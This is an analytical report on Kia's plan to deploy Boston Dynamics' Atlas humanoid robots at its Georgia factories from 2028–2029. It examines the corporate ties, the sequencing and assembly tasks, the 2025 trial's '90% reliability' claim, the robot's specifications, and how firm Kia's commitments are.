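# Kia's plan to use Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid robots in its Georgia factory

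## Kia, Boston Dynamics and the two Georgia factories

The South Korean carmaker Kia announced on 9 April 2026 that Atlas, a humanoid robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, would reach Kia's car factory in West Point, Georgia, in the second half of 2029 (Kia, 2026). Atlas is due to start in 2028 at a newer factory near Savannah that builds both Hyundai and Kia cars.

Atlas is a humanoid robot, which means it is built roughly like a person. It has two arms, stands on two legs and runs on electric motors. Carmakers have used robots for about fifty years, but most are arms bolted to the floor that each repeat one job. Kia wants a robot that can walk to where the work is and, in time, switch between jobs.

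### How the companies are related

Hyundai Motor Group consists of linked South Korean companies. Its car brands include Hyundai, Kia and Genesis, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026). Hyundai Motor makes the Hyundai and Genesis cars. Kia is a separate company with its own chief executive, Ho Sung Song, and its own factories and shareholders. Hyundai Motor is its largest shareholder, which is why Claims Journal's *Kia to Use Robots in US, Debut Software Car and Hybrid Truck* (2026) uses the term "sister brand". Hyundai Mobis, the group's parts maker, is working with Boston Dynamics on Atlas's next generation of actuators, the motor units that drive the robot's joints.

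Hyundai Motor Group owns most of Boston Dynamics, which is best known for Spot, a four-legged robot that looks like a dog. In 2026 the group moved to buy the remaining shares. Kia is one of the group companies that hold the stake, so it owns part of the firm whose robots it plans to use.

Zack Jackowski, the chief product and technology officer of Boston Dynamics, gave part of the presentation at Kia's investor day in April. The slides, *2026 CEO Investor Day* (2026), put demand in the group's own factories at 25,000 robots. Those factories give Boston Dynamics a first market and a source of training data, and the company expects to collect millions of hours of data within five years. Large orders should lower the cost of each robot by letting the group buy and build parts in bulk. Kia gets robots for its production lines, and as a shareholder it gains if Boston Dynamics sells Atlas to other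 firms. The two companies are also working on a parcel delivery system in which Stretch, a box-handling robot, loads Kia's vans and Spot carries heavy items up the customer's stairs.

The figure of 25,000 shows the scale of the group's plans, but because of these ties it is weaker evidence of Atlas's merits than an order of that size from a carmaker with no stake in Boston Dynamics would be. A part-owner has reasons to buy Atlas even if it isn't the cheapest way to get a job done.

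### Two factories that are easy to confuse

News reports often mix up the two plants. The headline of The Next Web's *Kia cuts EV target, confirms electric pickup* puts Atlas in Kia's "Georgia factories", although only West Point is Kia's own. *현대차, 美 메타플랜트 최대 80만대 생산 추진⋯현지 생산 비중 80%로* (설, 2026), a Korean story about the Savannah factory, ran with a photograph of welding robots at West Point. *Hyundai expanding West Point factory, adding 320 jobs* (Donastorg, 2026) is about a third site, which belongs to Hyundai Transys, another subsidiary, and has no part in Kia's announcement.

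| | The Metaplant | Kia's West Point plant |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | Hyundai Motor Group Metaplant America (HMGMA) | Kia AutoLand Georgia (KaGA) |
| Place | Ellabell, near Savannah | West Point, about 250 miles further west |
| Opened | October 2024 | 2009 |
| Models in 2026 | Hyundai Ioniq 5 and Ioniq 9 (both electric), Kia Sportage hybrid | Petrol Kia Sportage and four others; Kia's electric EV6 and EV9 come from here |
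| How cars move along the line | On robot sleds | On fixed conveyors |
| Planned start for Atlas | 2028 | Second half of 2029 |

Kia only recently began building cars at the Metaplant. In *At the Hyundai Metaplant, manufacturing grows to three models*, Van Brimmer (2026) described the 2 June ceremony for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC), with Georgia's governor at the wheel of the first Sportage hybrid. It was the first Kia built at the factory and the first car built there that takes fuel. Hyundai eventually wants to build ten or more electric and hybrid models at the site.

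The planned size of the Metaplant has kept growing. Hyundai announced it in 2022 as a factory for 300,000 cars a year and later raised the target to 500,000. In June 2026 Chris Susock, the plant's chief manufacturing officer, told Van Brimmer that the target was now 580,000, to be reached in 2028. Two months later Hansen (2026), in *Hyundai weighs expanding Georgia factory, which could top Tesla for capacity*, still gave the target as 500,000 and reported that Hyundai's chief executive was considering 700,000 to 800,000, but that no decision had been made. In June the plant was running a single shift. Managers expected to add a second in the autumn and want a third by 2028 so that the plant can run around the clock.

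Counts of its workers also differ. In May, the AJC reported more than 1,700 employees. In July, AJC's *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything* (2026) gave a figure of more than 3,800 for the end of 2025, taken from reports Hyundai files to show it is complying with a state incentive deal. That deal also covers the battery factory on the campus, which may explain the gap. Hyundai has promised 8,100 full-time jobs by 2031.

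West Point is an older kind of factory, where physical conveyors carry the cars and adding a new type of car can mean tearing out some of the conveyors. Kia recently spent $200 million to refit the plant for electric vehicles and newer technology, and the AJC reports that adding electric cars to the lines took about ten months. The Metaplant took two weeks to bring in the Sportage hybrid, because its staff could program new routes for the sleds that carry the cars. Those figures somewhat overstate the Metaplant's advantage, since Van Brimmer says the Sportage also required a second welding line with hundreds of robots, which Hyundai installed in December 2025 and switched on in May. Software already directs how parts and cars move at the Metaplant, and a new robot such as Atlas can take its instructions from the same systems. Kia still has to put much of this in place at West Point.

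### Who does what on the way from sheet metal to finished car

Presses in the stamping shop shape sheet metal into panels, the welding shop joins the panels into a bare car body, and the paint shop coats it. General assembly then adds everything else, from the motor and the doors to the carpets.

Robots do most of the work in the first three of these shops at the Metaplant. AJC's *Can man and (dog) robot work together?* (2026) reports more than 1,000 of them, including machines that stamp, weld, paint, lift and inspect. Hundreds of automated guided vehicles, low sleds that replace conveyors, carry car bodies and parts across the floor. Spot walks the welding line and checks the joints. Journalists from The Korea Daily, a Korean-American newspaper, toured the plant in April. Their article *Robots Over Humans?* describes robot arms moving in unison and Spot at work, but no Atlas.

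Fixed arms suit these shops because stamped panels are rigid and can arrive in the same position every time, so an arm can repeat one motion. The jobs were also hard on people. Before robots, two workers had to lift each car door, which weighs about a hundred pounds, and welders made every joint by hand, even at awkward angles.

Most of the remaining handwork is in general assembly. Brent Stubbs, the Metaplant's chief administrative officer, told the AJC that a typical assembly shop has perhaps 30 robots and that his has over 300, working among 500 people. Robot arms lift heavy parts and bolt them on. People position seat belts, snap buttons into place and monitor the machines with tablets in hand. The training centre next door gives some idea of their other tasks. Recruits there spend a 40-hour practice week fitting steering wheels, airbags, wiring harnesses, brake lines and trim to mock-up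 cars while standing on a slow conveyor belt that keeps pace with the car. The AJC reports that the centre added the belt after many of its early graduates became disoriented, even dizzy, on the real one.

People keep these jobs because the parts are hard for robots to handle, according to Jerald Roach, who heads general assembly. Hoses, wires, carpets and trim panels are soft and do not bend the same way twice, so an arm that repeats a fixed motion will eventually miss. A person feels the hose resist and adjusts. "That sense of feel is very hard to teach automation," Roach told the AJC, adding that he did not see the need for it going away. Roach works for Hyundai and was speaking on a press tour, so his forecast deserves some caution. His account of the difficulty is easier to trust, since even a plant with ten times the usual number of robots still needs hundreds of people in this shop.

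### Sequencing and assembly

Hyundai Motor Group (2026) announced in January that Atlas would do "sequencing tasks" at the Metaplant by 2028. This first job involves taking parts out of storage and placing them in the order in which the cars on the line will need them, so that workers have the right part to fit.

Steering wheels illustrate how sequencing differs from assembly. One of the Metaplant's two assembly lines builds all three models, mixed together. Suppose the next cars on it are an Ioniq 9, a Sportage and an Ioniq 5, each needing a different wheel. Whoever does the sequencing reads the order, finds the Ioniq 9 wheel on its rack, unpacks it and puts it in the first slot of a cart. The Sportage wheel goes in the second slot and the Ioniq 5 wheel in the third. A sled then takes the cart to the line, where the worker picks up the wheels in order without searching or choosing.

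Assembly starts when that worker takes a wheel off the cart. The worker lines it up with the steering column, pushes it on until it seats, connects the wiring for the airbag and the buttons, and tightens the bolt to a set force. If a robot grips the wheel a centimetre off centre while sequencing, the wheel will probably still land in its slot. During assembly, the same error would make the wheel miss the steering column, and a robot that pushes anyway may damage the part. A wheel in the wrong slot can hold up the line, but someone can usually fix that by fetching another, whereas a badly fitted steering wheel is a safety defect.

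The plan for Atlas follows this order of difficulty. AJC's *Hyundai to deploy AI-powered humanoid robots at Georgia auto factory* (2026) gives 2030 as the date by which the robots should begin assembling components. At the same event, leaders of Boston Dynamics conceded that Atlas lacked the dexterity to threaten many human jobs. They had a reason to reassure workers, but their statement also fits the schedule, which leaves tasks that depend on touch until later.

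Building more models on one line also requires more sequencing. A worker on a single-model line can often take parts from one bin all day, but with ten models, each in several versions, the bins no longer fit beside the line, and someone has to choose and arrange the parts elsewhere. The Metaplant's flexibility therefore creates much of the work that Hyundai wants to give to Atlas.

### Does the robot need to look like a person?

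Sequencing does not obviously require a robot with legs. The first argument for using one is that engineers designed the aisles, racks and containers of car factories for people, so a robot of about human size and reach can use them as they are. The owner does not have to move the racks or stop production to install new equipment. This should matter most in an older plant such as West Point.

The other attraction is that Atlas could do several jobs. A fixed arm makes sense when one job fills the whole shift, but many factory jobs do not. A picking station may be busy for only twenty minutes in the hour, leaving a fixed arm idle for the rest, whereas a robot that can walk could work at another station. The Drive's *Your next Hyundai may be built by a humanoid robot in Georgia* makes this contrast between Atlas and the specialised machines already at the Metaplant, and the slides from Kia's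 investor day list 16 "high-value" tasks for the robot in the group's plants. If one machine can learn many of them, the group can also spread the cost of developing it over far more units.

Wheeled robots and fixed arms have some advantages over legged robots. Every leg joint is another actuator to buy, power and maintain. A two-legged robot has to balance constantly, even while swinging a heavy part, and it can fall if it loses power. An arm bolted to the floor doesn't have to balance, so it can move faster and repeat a motion more exactly. A wheeled base stands still if it loses power.

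Car factories also suit wheeled robots. The Metaplant's floors are smooth enough for hundreds of sleds to cross them all day. Boston Dynamics itself put Stretch, its truck-unloading robot, on a wheeled base with a single arm. Some of the praise for humanoids applies to any robot that moves around. Steven Ferguson of the Georgia Tech Manufacturing Institute told the AJC that humanoids and robot dogs "don't just stay in one station". A wheeled robot with two arms could reach many of the same racks as a humanoid. Legs are worth having only where wheels cannot go, or where a wheeled base heavy enough to be stable would be too wide for the aisle.

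Kia's plan weakens the argument that humanoid robots suit existing factories because the buildings were designed for people. Kia's slides link faster adoption of robots at West Point to higher spending on infrastructure and on a "software-defined factory", the group's term for a plant whose machines and material flows run on shared software. So Kia expects to change the factory even for a humanoid robot. A company already paying to change how parts move could design those changes to suit a cheaper wheeled robot.

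The case for Atlas therefore rests mostly on the variety of tasks it can do, and in the first years it will do few. A robot that only sequences parts competes directly with wheeled machines on cost and speed. Atlas has a clearer advantage if it can also do assembly and switch between the two within a shift.

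## From Hyundai's purchase to its plan for Atlas, 2021 to January 2026

Hyundai Motor Group took control of Boston Dynamics on 21 June 2021, when it completed its purchase of 80% of the company from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. Hyundai Motor Group (2021) put the value of the whole company at $1.1 billion and did not disclose the other terms. At that valuation, the 80% stake was worth $880 million, the usual figure in later articles. Some of these articles, including The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics shows Atlas humanoid working at Georgia Hyundai plant* (2026), do not mention that Hyundai bought only 80%.

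Three Hyundai group companies and the group's chairman, Chung Euisun, shared the purchase of Boston Dynamics. Lee's *Hyundai Motor Completes Acquisition of Global Robotics Company 'Boston Dynamics'* lists stakes of 30% for Hyundai Motor, 20% for Hyundai Mobis, 10% for the logistics company Hyundai Glovis, and 20% for Chung. Chung put in about 240 billion won, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai's Georgia plant to use Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid robot from October* (2025). Kia is not on Lee's list and became a shareholder later.

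In 2021 Boston Dynamics had only one robot in regular commercial use, Spot, which had been on sale for a year and had hundreds of units at work. Stretch had just made its debut, and Atlas was a research machine. Four years after Hyundai's purchase, Boston Dynamics had still not made a profit, and the Korea JoongAng Daily called Atlas's success crucial to the company's value.

### From hydraulic fluid to electric motors

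The first Atlas dates from 2013. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, sponsored it, and its designers intended it for search and rescue, according to Chen's *Boston Dynamics retires decade-old hydraulic Atlas, unveils next-gen commercial electric model*. Pressurised fluid drove its joints. Over the following decade it became able to run, dance and do backflips, which made it famous but gave factories no reason to buy it. It also leaked, and Boston Dynamics' retirement video for the robot shows fluid gushing out after several of its accidents, according to the engineering magazine Drives & Controls.

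Boston Dynamics retired this machine on 16 April 2024 and introduced an electric one the same week. Its announcement, *Electric New Era for Atlas*, presented the new robot as a machine for real-world applications. According to the company's *Atlas Evolution from Research Robot to Industrial Humanoid* (2026), electric motors made Atlas simpler and quieter and used less energy, and its commercial development began with this change. Electric motors also suited Hyundai, the new owner, because a car parts maker such as Hyundai Mobis can develop and mass-produce electric actuators.

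In the new design, Boston Dynamics also removed the wires that normally cross a robot's joints, so the limbs, torso and head can rotate continuously. CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot* describes Atlas reversing direction by rotating its upper body 180 degrees, whereas a person would have to turn around. Scott Kuindersma, the company's head of robotics research, told CBS that such wires tend to break over time, so removing them should also make the robot more reliable.

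In autumn 2024, Boston Dynamics released a three-minute video of the electric Atlas moving engine covers between containers in a mock factory. According to Popular Science's *Oh good, the humanoid robots are working on their own*, the company said nobody had scripted the movements or steered the robot. The task was a form of sequencing, the job Atlas would later get at the Metaplant.

Jackowski explained the choice of job in *Getting Real with Humanoids*, about a year after the electric robot's debut. The parts sit in dark compartments inside the suppliers' containers, some close to the floor and others near the top. While the robot works, dollies leave with the sorted parts and new containers arrive. A complete system would have to handle thousands of different parts, some of them heavy, such as suspension strut assemblies. If a grasp fails, the robot has to notice and recover. Because of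 these difficulties, people still do this work, even though the group automates so much else.

### The pledge to buy "tens of thousands" of robots

On 3 April 2025, Boston Dynamics announced that Hyundai Motor Group, already an owner of the company, would buy "tens of thousands of robots in the next few years" (Boston Dynamics, 2025). The purchase was part of a $21 billion investment in the United States, including $6 billion for innovation and partnerships with American companies. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, expected the group to become its biggest customer.

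The pledge covered robots of every kind, with no breakdown by model. Its only near-term uses were for Spot, which was already inspecting equipment in the group's factories. Atlas would follow "in the future". A month later, Robotics & Automation News (2025) wrote that the tens of thousands included Spot and Stretch, but that Atlas had not yet had its first commercial proof of concept, a limited trial to find out whether a robot can do a job.

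Even spread over three models, the number was very large for Boston Dynamics. By its own count in early 2026, the company had placed a little over 2,000 Spots and Stretches with customers in the previous five years. An order for "tens of thousands" would mean at least 20,000 robots, about ten times as many.

In January 2026, Boston Dynamics still described the promise as covering tens of thousands of its robots in general. On the same day, Hyundai Motor Group wrote that it expected demand for tens of thousands of Atlas units alone, which was much more ambitious. The April 2025 announcement had referred to robots in general and was not an order specifically for humanoids.

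### The trial at the Metaplant in October 2025

In July 2025, the Korea JoongAng Daily broke the news that Atlas would have its first factory trial at the Metaplant in October. A Boston Dynamics spokesperson confirmed that the test would be "our first proof of concept" and that the task would be sequencing. The newspaper also gave 2028 as the expected year of Atlas's market launch, so that date could not have been based on the trial's results.

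That summer, in a written interview with The Asia Business Daily titled *Humanoid Robots Will Accelerate Labor Automation*, Kuindersma conceded that humanoids still fell short of people in agility, reliability and common sense. He thought a fully general-purpose humanoid was several years away.

The trial went ahead on schedule, in October according to The American Bazaar. Atlas sorted roof racks for the assembly line while workers watched. Boston Dynamics had invited the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, which broadcast the footage on 4 January 2026, the evening before Hyundai's launch event. Jackowski told the programme that this was the first time Atlas had left the laboratory to do real work. The robot was the prototype, about 1.75 metres tall and 90 kilograms, with a three-fingered gripper.

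Reports differ slightly on how independently Atlas worked in the test. The Robot Report wrote that it sorted the racks "without human help", and a post from the time of the broadcast, which Transport Topics reprinted, also described it as working autonomously. heise online's *Atlas sorts car parts* places the test in the factory's parts warehouse and says the robot worked "largely" without human assistance. The difference matters because a robot that needed help every few minutes would still need a worker beside it.

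Boston Dynamics has used several names for the event. Its spokesperson called it a "proof of concept", and the company later called it a "completed deployment" in its product announcement. The robot's product page, *Atlas*, describes field testing under the heading "First customer pilot". The more modest names fit the known facts better. The Robot Report and The American Bazaar both wrote that Atlas "practiced" the task, and neither established whether the racks it sorted ended up on cars.

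The companies' public accounts do not give the number of days, robots or parts involved, and roof racks are the only part they name. The only published result is in Kia's April 2026 investor slides, where the company described the 2025 proof of concept as "successfully completed" with "90%+ reliability". Kia also said there that Atlas handled large parts, complex packaging and changes in its surroundings, using behaviours developed through machine learning rather than fixed, programmed instructions.

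It does not state who took the measurements. The line is from Jackowski's part of the presentation, so the source is probably Boston Dynamics. If so, the developer evaluated its own robot and presented the result to investors in a company that owns part of the developer.

### What 90% reliability could mean

The slide doesn't define "reliability," which could mean very different things. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot makes 400 picks in an eight-hour shift, or one every 72 seconds, and fills dollies that hold ten parts each.

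| What "90%" might measure | Result over one shift |
|---|---|
| Picks that succeed | 40 of 400 picks fail |
| Dollies with every part correct | 4 of 40 dollies contain an error |
| Time the robot is running | 48 minutes of stoppage, with the error rate unknown |
| Picks finished without human help | 40 calls for a person, though the parts may all end up in the right place |

A robot that fills 90% of its ten-part dollies correctly would be far better than one that gets 90% of its picks right. If errors are independent, the first robot needs a success rate of about 99% on each pick, while the second would fill only about 35% of its dollies without a mistake.

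The success rate is most naturally read as the share of picks that succeed, and on that reading a robot that does well in a trial still has to improve a lot before it is useful. At 400 picks a shift, a 90% success rate leaves 40 failures, 99% leaves 4, and 99.9% leaves 0.4, or two in a week of five shifts. Each improvement means eliminating nine in ten of the remaining failures, and those left tend to be unusual cases that engineers did not foresee.

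If a person needs two minutes to fix each of these failures, a robot at 90% takes up 80 minutes of a worker's shift, so one worker could look after six robots at most. At 99%, it takes up eight minutes. The real numbers would be worse, because several robots can fail at once and the worker has to walk to each one.

Some failures are also more serious than others. A robot that drops a roof rack, notices and picks it up again loses a few seconds. If it puts the wrong rack in a slot without noticing, the rack goes to the line, where an installer has to catch the mistake. The slide does not distinguish between these failures or give the robot's speed. A robot can reach a high success rate by working slowly and still be too slow to supply the line.

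More attempts also give a more precise estimate of the success rate. If Atlas succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99% (the 95% confidence interval). With 1,800 successes in 2,000 attempts, the range narrows to about 89% to 91%. A trial with a television crew present might have produced a sample of either size.

For a first trial, 90% would be a respectable result. It suggests that the prototype could see, grip and carry awkward parts in a building that Boston Dynamics did not control. But a person who got one part in ten wrong would not keep the job, and Jackowski set a similar standard for robots before the trial, writing that a robot "isn't valuable" if it needs frequent help or damages parts. Kia's slides list another proof of concept for 2026, then still in planning, so the companies evidently had more to learn before regular production.

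### The product version and its specifications

Hyundai Motor Group presented its plan for Atlas on 5 January 2026 at CES, the annual technology trade show in Las Vegas. The presentation centred on a new version of the robot that Boston Dynamics intended to sell. It stands 1.9 metres tall, about 15 centimetres taller than the machine in the October trial, and weighs about the same. Jackowski, quoted by Boston Dynamics (2026), said it had far fewer unique parts than before, all compatible with car industry supply chains.

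Most of the specifications below are Boston Dynamics' own ratings. They come from its sales sheet, *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026), which it published before any customer had worked with the product.

**Joints and reach.** Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom, or independent ways its joints can move, while a standard factory arm has six. The extra joints let the robot reach around the wall of a container or crouch for a part near the floor. Because its torso rotates, it can also take a part from a rack behind it and put it on a cart in front without moving its feet. The number is a poor measure of skill, though, because software has to coordinate all those movements. The robot's reach of 2.3 metres is presumably its height above the floor. That would let it use shelves well above head height, so the factory wouldn't have to lower its racks.

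News reports of the launch mostly gave Atlas's peak load of 50 kilograms (110 pounds), which it can lift only briefly. Its rating for sustained work is 30 kilograms, or 20 with one hand. The sustained rating is the relevant one for a job the robot repeats hundreds of times a shift. A car door weighs about 100 pounds (45 kilograms), so Atlas might lift one but should not carry them all day. Engine covers are far lighter, so the quality of the robot's grip will matter more than its strength when handling them.

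Each of Atlas's hands has three digits, one of which can swing around to serve as a thumb. This lets the hand pinch small objects between two fingers or open wide to grasp large ones. Touch sensors in the fingers and palm give the robot some of the feel that assembly work requires. Kuindersma told CBS that controlling the gripper's force precisely was still a challenge when people steer the robot to teach it a task.

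Atlas runs for four hours on one charge, or two if the work involves heavy lifting. It then walks to a charging station and changes its own battery in three minutes. Recharging takes an hour and a half, less time than a battery lasts even under heavy loads, so two batteries per robot are in principle enough for round-the-clock work, which Metaplant managers want by 2028. With heavy lifting, the robot would need twelve swaps a day, which would take 36 minutes, or about 2.5% of its time, plus the walking. The charger runs on 110 volts, the supply from an ordinary American socket, so a plant could install one without much new wiring.

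**Links to the factory's systems.** Sequencing depends on knowing which car comes next. Boston Dynamics' fleet software, Orbit, connects Atlas to the systems that schedule production and track stock, and the robot can identify parts with a barcode scanner or radio tags. Scanning each part before placing it could catch many wrong-part errors before they reach the line. These features are probably among the more useful ones for the job Hyundai has in mind.

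**Safety.** The sheet lists human detection and "fenceless guarding", which means that sensors replace the cage around a conventional robot arm. Without them, the factory would have to fence off every aisle the robot uses, and a walking robot would lose much of its appeal. The sheet does not explain how the robot reacts when someone approaches, or how it protects bystanders if it loses its balance. During the *60 Minutes* visit, the prototype fell while attempting a duck walk. Kuindersma welcomed the fall as a chance to learn something new about the system. That is a fair attitude in a laboratory, but on a factory floor, a 90-kilogram robot could injure a worker if it fell.

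Atlas is also dustproof, waterproof enough to be washed down, and able to work at temperatures from −20 to 40°C. These features probably won't matter much for sequencing roof racks indoors, but they could help Boston Dynamics sell Atlas to other industries.

The boldest claim was Hyundai Motor Group's statement that people could teach Atlas most tasks in under a day. Boston Dynamics added that a task learned by one robot could pass at once to the whole fleet. Atlas's first regular job was still two years away, probably because teaching a robot to do something once is much quicker than getting it to do the same thing thousands of times without trouble. Playter told CBS that software can advance very quickly but that building reliable machines takes time.

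### What the audience saw and what Hyundai promised

The robot that moved on stage in Las Vegas was the prototype. WBUR's *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics unveil humanoid robot Atlas at CES* (2026) reports that it got up from the floor, walked around for several minutes, waved and swivelled its head. An engineer was steering it from nearby. Jackowski said the steering was only for the demonstration and that Atlas would move by itself in real work. The performance looked flawless and was good evidence of the robot's balance and build, but it was no evidence of autonomy. The best support available for autonomy was the October trial and the company's own videos.

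At the end the prototype swung its arms towards a static blue model of the product version. The product did not yet operate, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Effortless Handstands and L-Sits... Wow, Atlas Amazes*, and Boston Dynamics first published footage of one in action on 5 May. That robot, with the serial number 001 on its torso, showed impressive control but did not handle any car parts. It did a handstand and held its legs out horizontally for about five seconds while resting on its hands.

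At the launch, the companies presented a working prototype and a product that nobody outside the companies had seen move, and they made promises about the next four years. Boston Dynamics said that it would start production at its Boston headquarters immediately and that customers had already claimed every Atlas planned for 2026. It said those robots would go to Hyundai's Robotics Metaplant Application Center (RMAC), where they would train, and to Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that would develop models for them. Other customers would have to wait until early 2027.

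The 2026 Atlas robots were "fully committed," but Boston Dynamics did not publish how many there were. They were for learning and development at Hyundai, its majority owner, and Google DeepMind, its research partner. Neither had agreed to put them straight into regular production. The commitment shows that both partners wanted to work with Atlas, but it is little evidence of what an unconnected factory owner would pay for it.

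Hyundai Motor Group also promised a production system able to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028, with a new US factory of that capacity. The factory was part of the group's US investment, which had grown from $21 billion to $26 billion. Axios reported that the plan was to build 30,000 Atlas humanoids a year at the Metaplant. Hyundai's own announcement referred only to "robot units", which could include Spot and Stretch, and did not name a site for the factory.

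A factory with capacity for 30,000 robots a year may make far fewer. At full output, the plant would take about ten months to build the 25,000 robots that Kia's slides give as the group's own demand. After that, it would depend on outside buyers, replacements or new uses within the group.

Hyundai attached conditions to its dates for factory work. Atlas would begin in 2028 with jobs such as sequencing, where it had shown benefits for safety and quality, and move on to assembling components by 2030. Repetitive work with heavy loads and other complex operations would come later. Hyundai called the method "process-by-process validation", meaning that Atlas has to succeed at each job before Hyundai gives it the next. This is a sensible way to introduce an unproven machine. It also lets Hyundai meet its 2028 date with a handful of robots on one task, because the company did not commit to a number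 of robots at the Metaplant for that year or publish the success rate that Atlas would have to reach.

In the January plan, Hyundai Motor Group listed Kia alongside Hyundai Motor as a provider of factories, process control and production data, but gave no date for Atlas at any Kia plant. The source who told the Korea JoongAng Daily about the Metaplant trial had mentioned Kia's EVO plant at Gwangmyeong, South Korea, as a possible later site, but not its West Point factory.

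## What Kia confirmed in April 2026

At its annual investor day in Seoul on 9 April 2026, Kia gave a date for deploying Atlas at its West Point factory. Kia wrote in its press release that Boston Dynamics "plans to begin full-scale deployment" of the robot at the Metaplant in 2028, followed by a "phased expansion" to West Point in the second half of 2029. Deployment is also planned at other group factories around the world.

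The West Point date was the main news about Atlas. The 2028 start at the Metaplant and the factory to build 30,000 robots a year were already in Hyundai's January plan. In *CID 2026 Review*, a client note from the Korean brokerage iM Securities, Lee Sang-su (2026) wrote that the market was disappointed by how little was new. Boston Dynamics' part of the presentation took up only 20 of the 189 slides.

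### The order of deployment

One of Kia's slides shows a "high level deployment plan" on a timeline from 2027 to "2034+", with sequencing and assembly listed separately. The slide and the press release together give the following order.

| Step | Date | Kia's wording in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept at the Metaplant | 2025 | "Successfully completed" |
| Another proof of concept, probably for assembly | 2026 | "Planning in progress" |
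| Pilot at the Metaplant | No date | "In progress" |
| Deployment at the Metaplant | From 2028 | "Full-scale" |
| Deployment at West Point | From the second half of 2029 | "Phased expansion" |
| Deployment at other group factories | No date | "Global deployment" |

It is unclear what the pilot consisted of in April. Boston Dynamics had not yet shown the product version of Atlas moving, and journalists from The Korea Daily who toured the Metaplant that month did not describe seeing an Atlas. The companies may have been running prototypes out of visitors' sight or counting preparations as part of the pilot.

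The labels for the Metaplant, West Point and global deployment each appear twice on the slide, presumably once for sequencing and once for assembly. If so, Kia expects Atlas to eventually do both at West Point. Sequencing will almost certainly come first there too. Hyundai's target for assembly is 2030, so Atlas may not yet be assembling anything at the Metaplant when it arrives at West Point.

The dates also make it unclear how long Kia will have to learn from using Atlas at the Metaplant before West Point starts using it. The gap could be almost two years (January 2028 to December 2029) or seven months (December 2028 to July 2029). With the shorter gap, any problem that appears only after a robot has worked for a year, such as a worn joint, would show up after West Point had already started using Atlas.

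### How firm the commitment is

Kia's release words the plan in several ways. A table near the top has the line "Deploys Atlas at HMGMA starting in 2028 and Kia AutoLand Georgia in 2029", which reads like a commitment by Kia. Further down, Kia says more cautiously that Boston Dynamics "plans to begin" deploying the robots. That sentence is the better guide because it specifies which half of the year is planned for West Point and describes the expansion as phased.

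Kia did not define "full-scale." It could mean a large number of robots, or it could mean that Atlas works regular shifts on real production rather than in a trial, which a dozen robots could do.

Kia did not publish any of the details that would make the West Point date a firm commitment: the number of robots for the plant, a purchase contract, a budget or the level of performance Atlas has to reach first. Kia's Korean slides have the same text on robots. In January Hyundai said that Atlas must be proven at each job before moving on to the next. The same rule presumably applies at West Point, but Kia did not repeat it.

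The slides end with a legal notice that words such as "plan" and "target" mark forward-looking statements, and that results may differ materially. Kia lists strikes, changes in regulation and the market's acceptance of new products among the possible causes. It also says it does not intend to update the statements, so it has not promised to announce a delay if the 2029 date slips. Companies routinely attach such notices to investor presentations, so this one doesn't suggest that Kia has particular doubts about Atlas.

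Kia's record with earlier targets is mixed. At its 2022 investor day, it set 2026 targets of 120 trillion won in revenue and 10 trillion won in operating profit, which many people thought too ambitious. Its plan for 2026 is now slightly above both. But it has cut its target for electric car sales in 2030 from 1.6 million in 2023, according to The Next Web, to 1.26 million in 2025 and 1 million in 2026. The electric car target is probably the closer comparison for Atlas, because it also depends on how quickly a new technology becomes good and cheap enough for people to want it.

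### The 16 processes

Kia wrote in its release that the group would begin with an "initial, selective application of Atlas to 16 core manufacturing processes" to improve safety, quality and productivity. The slides describe the same 16 as "high-value task opportunities", a weaker claim that means only that someone thinks the tasks would suit the robot. Both descriptions cover the group's factories in general, so Kia has not said that all 16 will be in use at West Point.

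Kia did not list the 16 either. The slides give a roadmap for Atlas that moves from repetitive tasks to straining ones and then to heavy objects. According to Lee Sang-su's summary of the questions and answers, the speakers said Atlas would first take over logistics work inside the car factories, which would include sequencing. Later it would move to the assembly line, for jobs that people find hard because they are repetitive or strain muscles and joints.

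How much of the work Atlas could already do depends on how the companies count processes. If sequencing roof racks, steering wheels and engine covers counts as three processes, a robot that can only sequence might cover many of the 16. If all sequencing counts as one, the other 15 require skills Atlas had not yet shown in a factory. The slides also promise a "direct ROI" (return on investment) and more flexible production, but give no figure for the return on any task.

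The Miami Herald's *Kia to deploy Atlas robots first in toughest factory jobs*, published in May, seems to reverse the order in Kia's own documents, which put sequencing first. According to its unnamed industry sources, Kia's chief executive, Ho Sung Song, told investors in Singapore and Hong Kong that Atlas would go first to difficult and physically demanding assembly processes. "Assembly" may loosely refer here to work in the assembly shop, where parts have to arrive in order. Kia's documents are stronger evidence than this secondhand account.

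### Where the figure of 25,000 robots comes from

In January, Hyundai Motor Group had spoken of demand for "tens of thousands" of Atlas robots. Kia's investor day slides gave a more specific figure but described it in two ways. According to the slide on Boston Dynamics' strengths, the group has "secured" internal demand for 25,000 units, while a few slides later, under the plans for Atlas, it has "identified" demand for more than 25,000.

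To an investor, secured demand suggests that a buyer has agreed to take the robots. Identifying demand only requires engineers to count the factory jobs that a robot might do. That count is useful for planning, but it depends on assumptions about the robot's speed, reliability and price. If Atlas turns out to be slower than a person, some of those jobs will no longer be worth giving to it.

"Identified" is probably more accurate. Kia published no order for 25,000 robots, and Hyundai's factories could hardly have tested Atlas on most of the jobs those robots would do. The slides also don't give the year by which the group would need the robots or a breakdown between Hyundai and Kia or by country, so nobody can calculate West Point's share from them.

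Later reports presented the estimate more firmly. By September, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026), in The Korea Times, reported that the group planned to use about 25,000 Atlas robots on Hyundai and Kia lines worldwide "over the next few years".

Investors also asked what the group would do with 30,000 humanoids or more. According to Lee Sang-su, the speakers replied that 30,000 was the capacity of the planned factory and that the official presentation contained no production figure. They said outside customers might take some of the robots, and that steady demand within the group made it less risky to look for those customers. That argument depends on the 25,000 figure, but the group has only identified that demand, and it could shrink just when Boston Dynamics needs it.

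### Why Kia wants new software at West Point first

Kia says it will extend its software-defined factory programme across its US operations to support the "accelerated deployment of Atlas". It did not explain how the programme would do this, but the requirements of a sequencing robot suggest a possible explanation.

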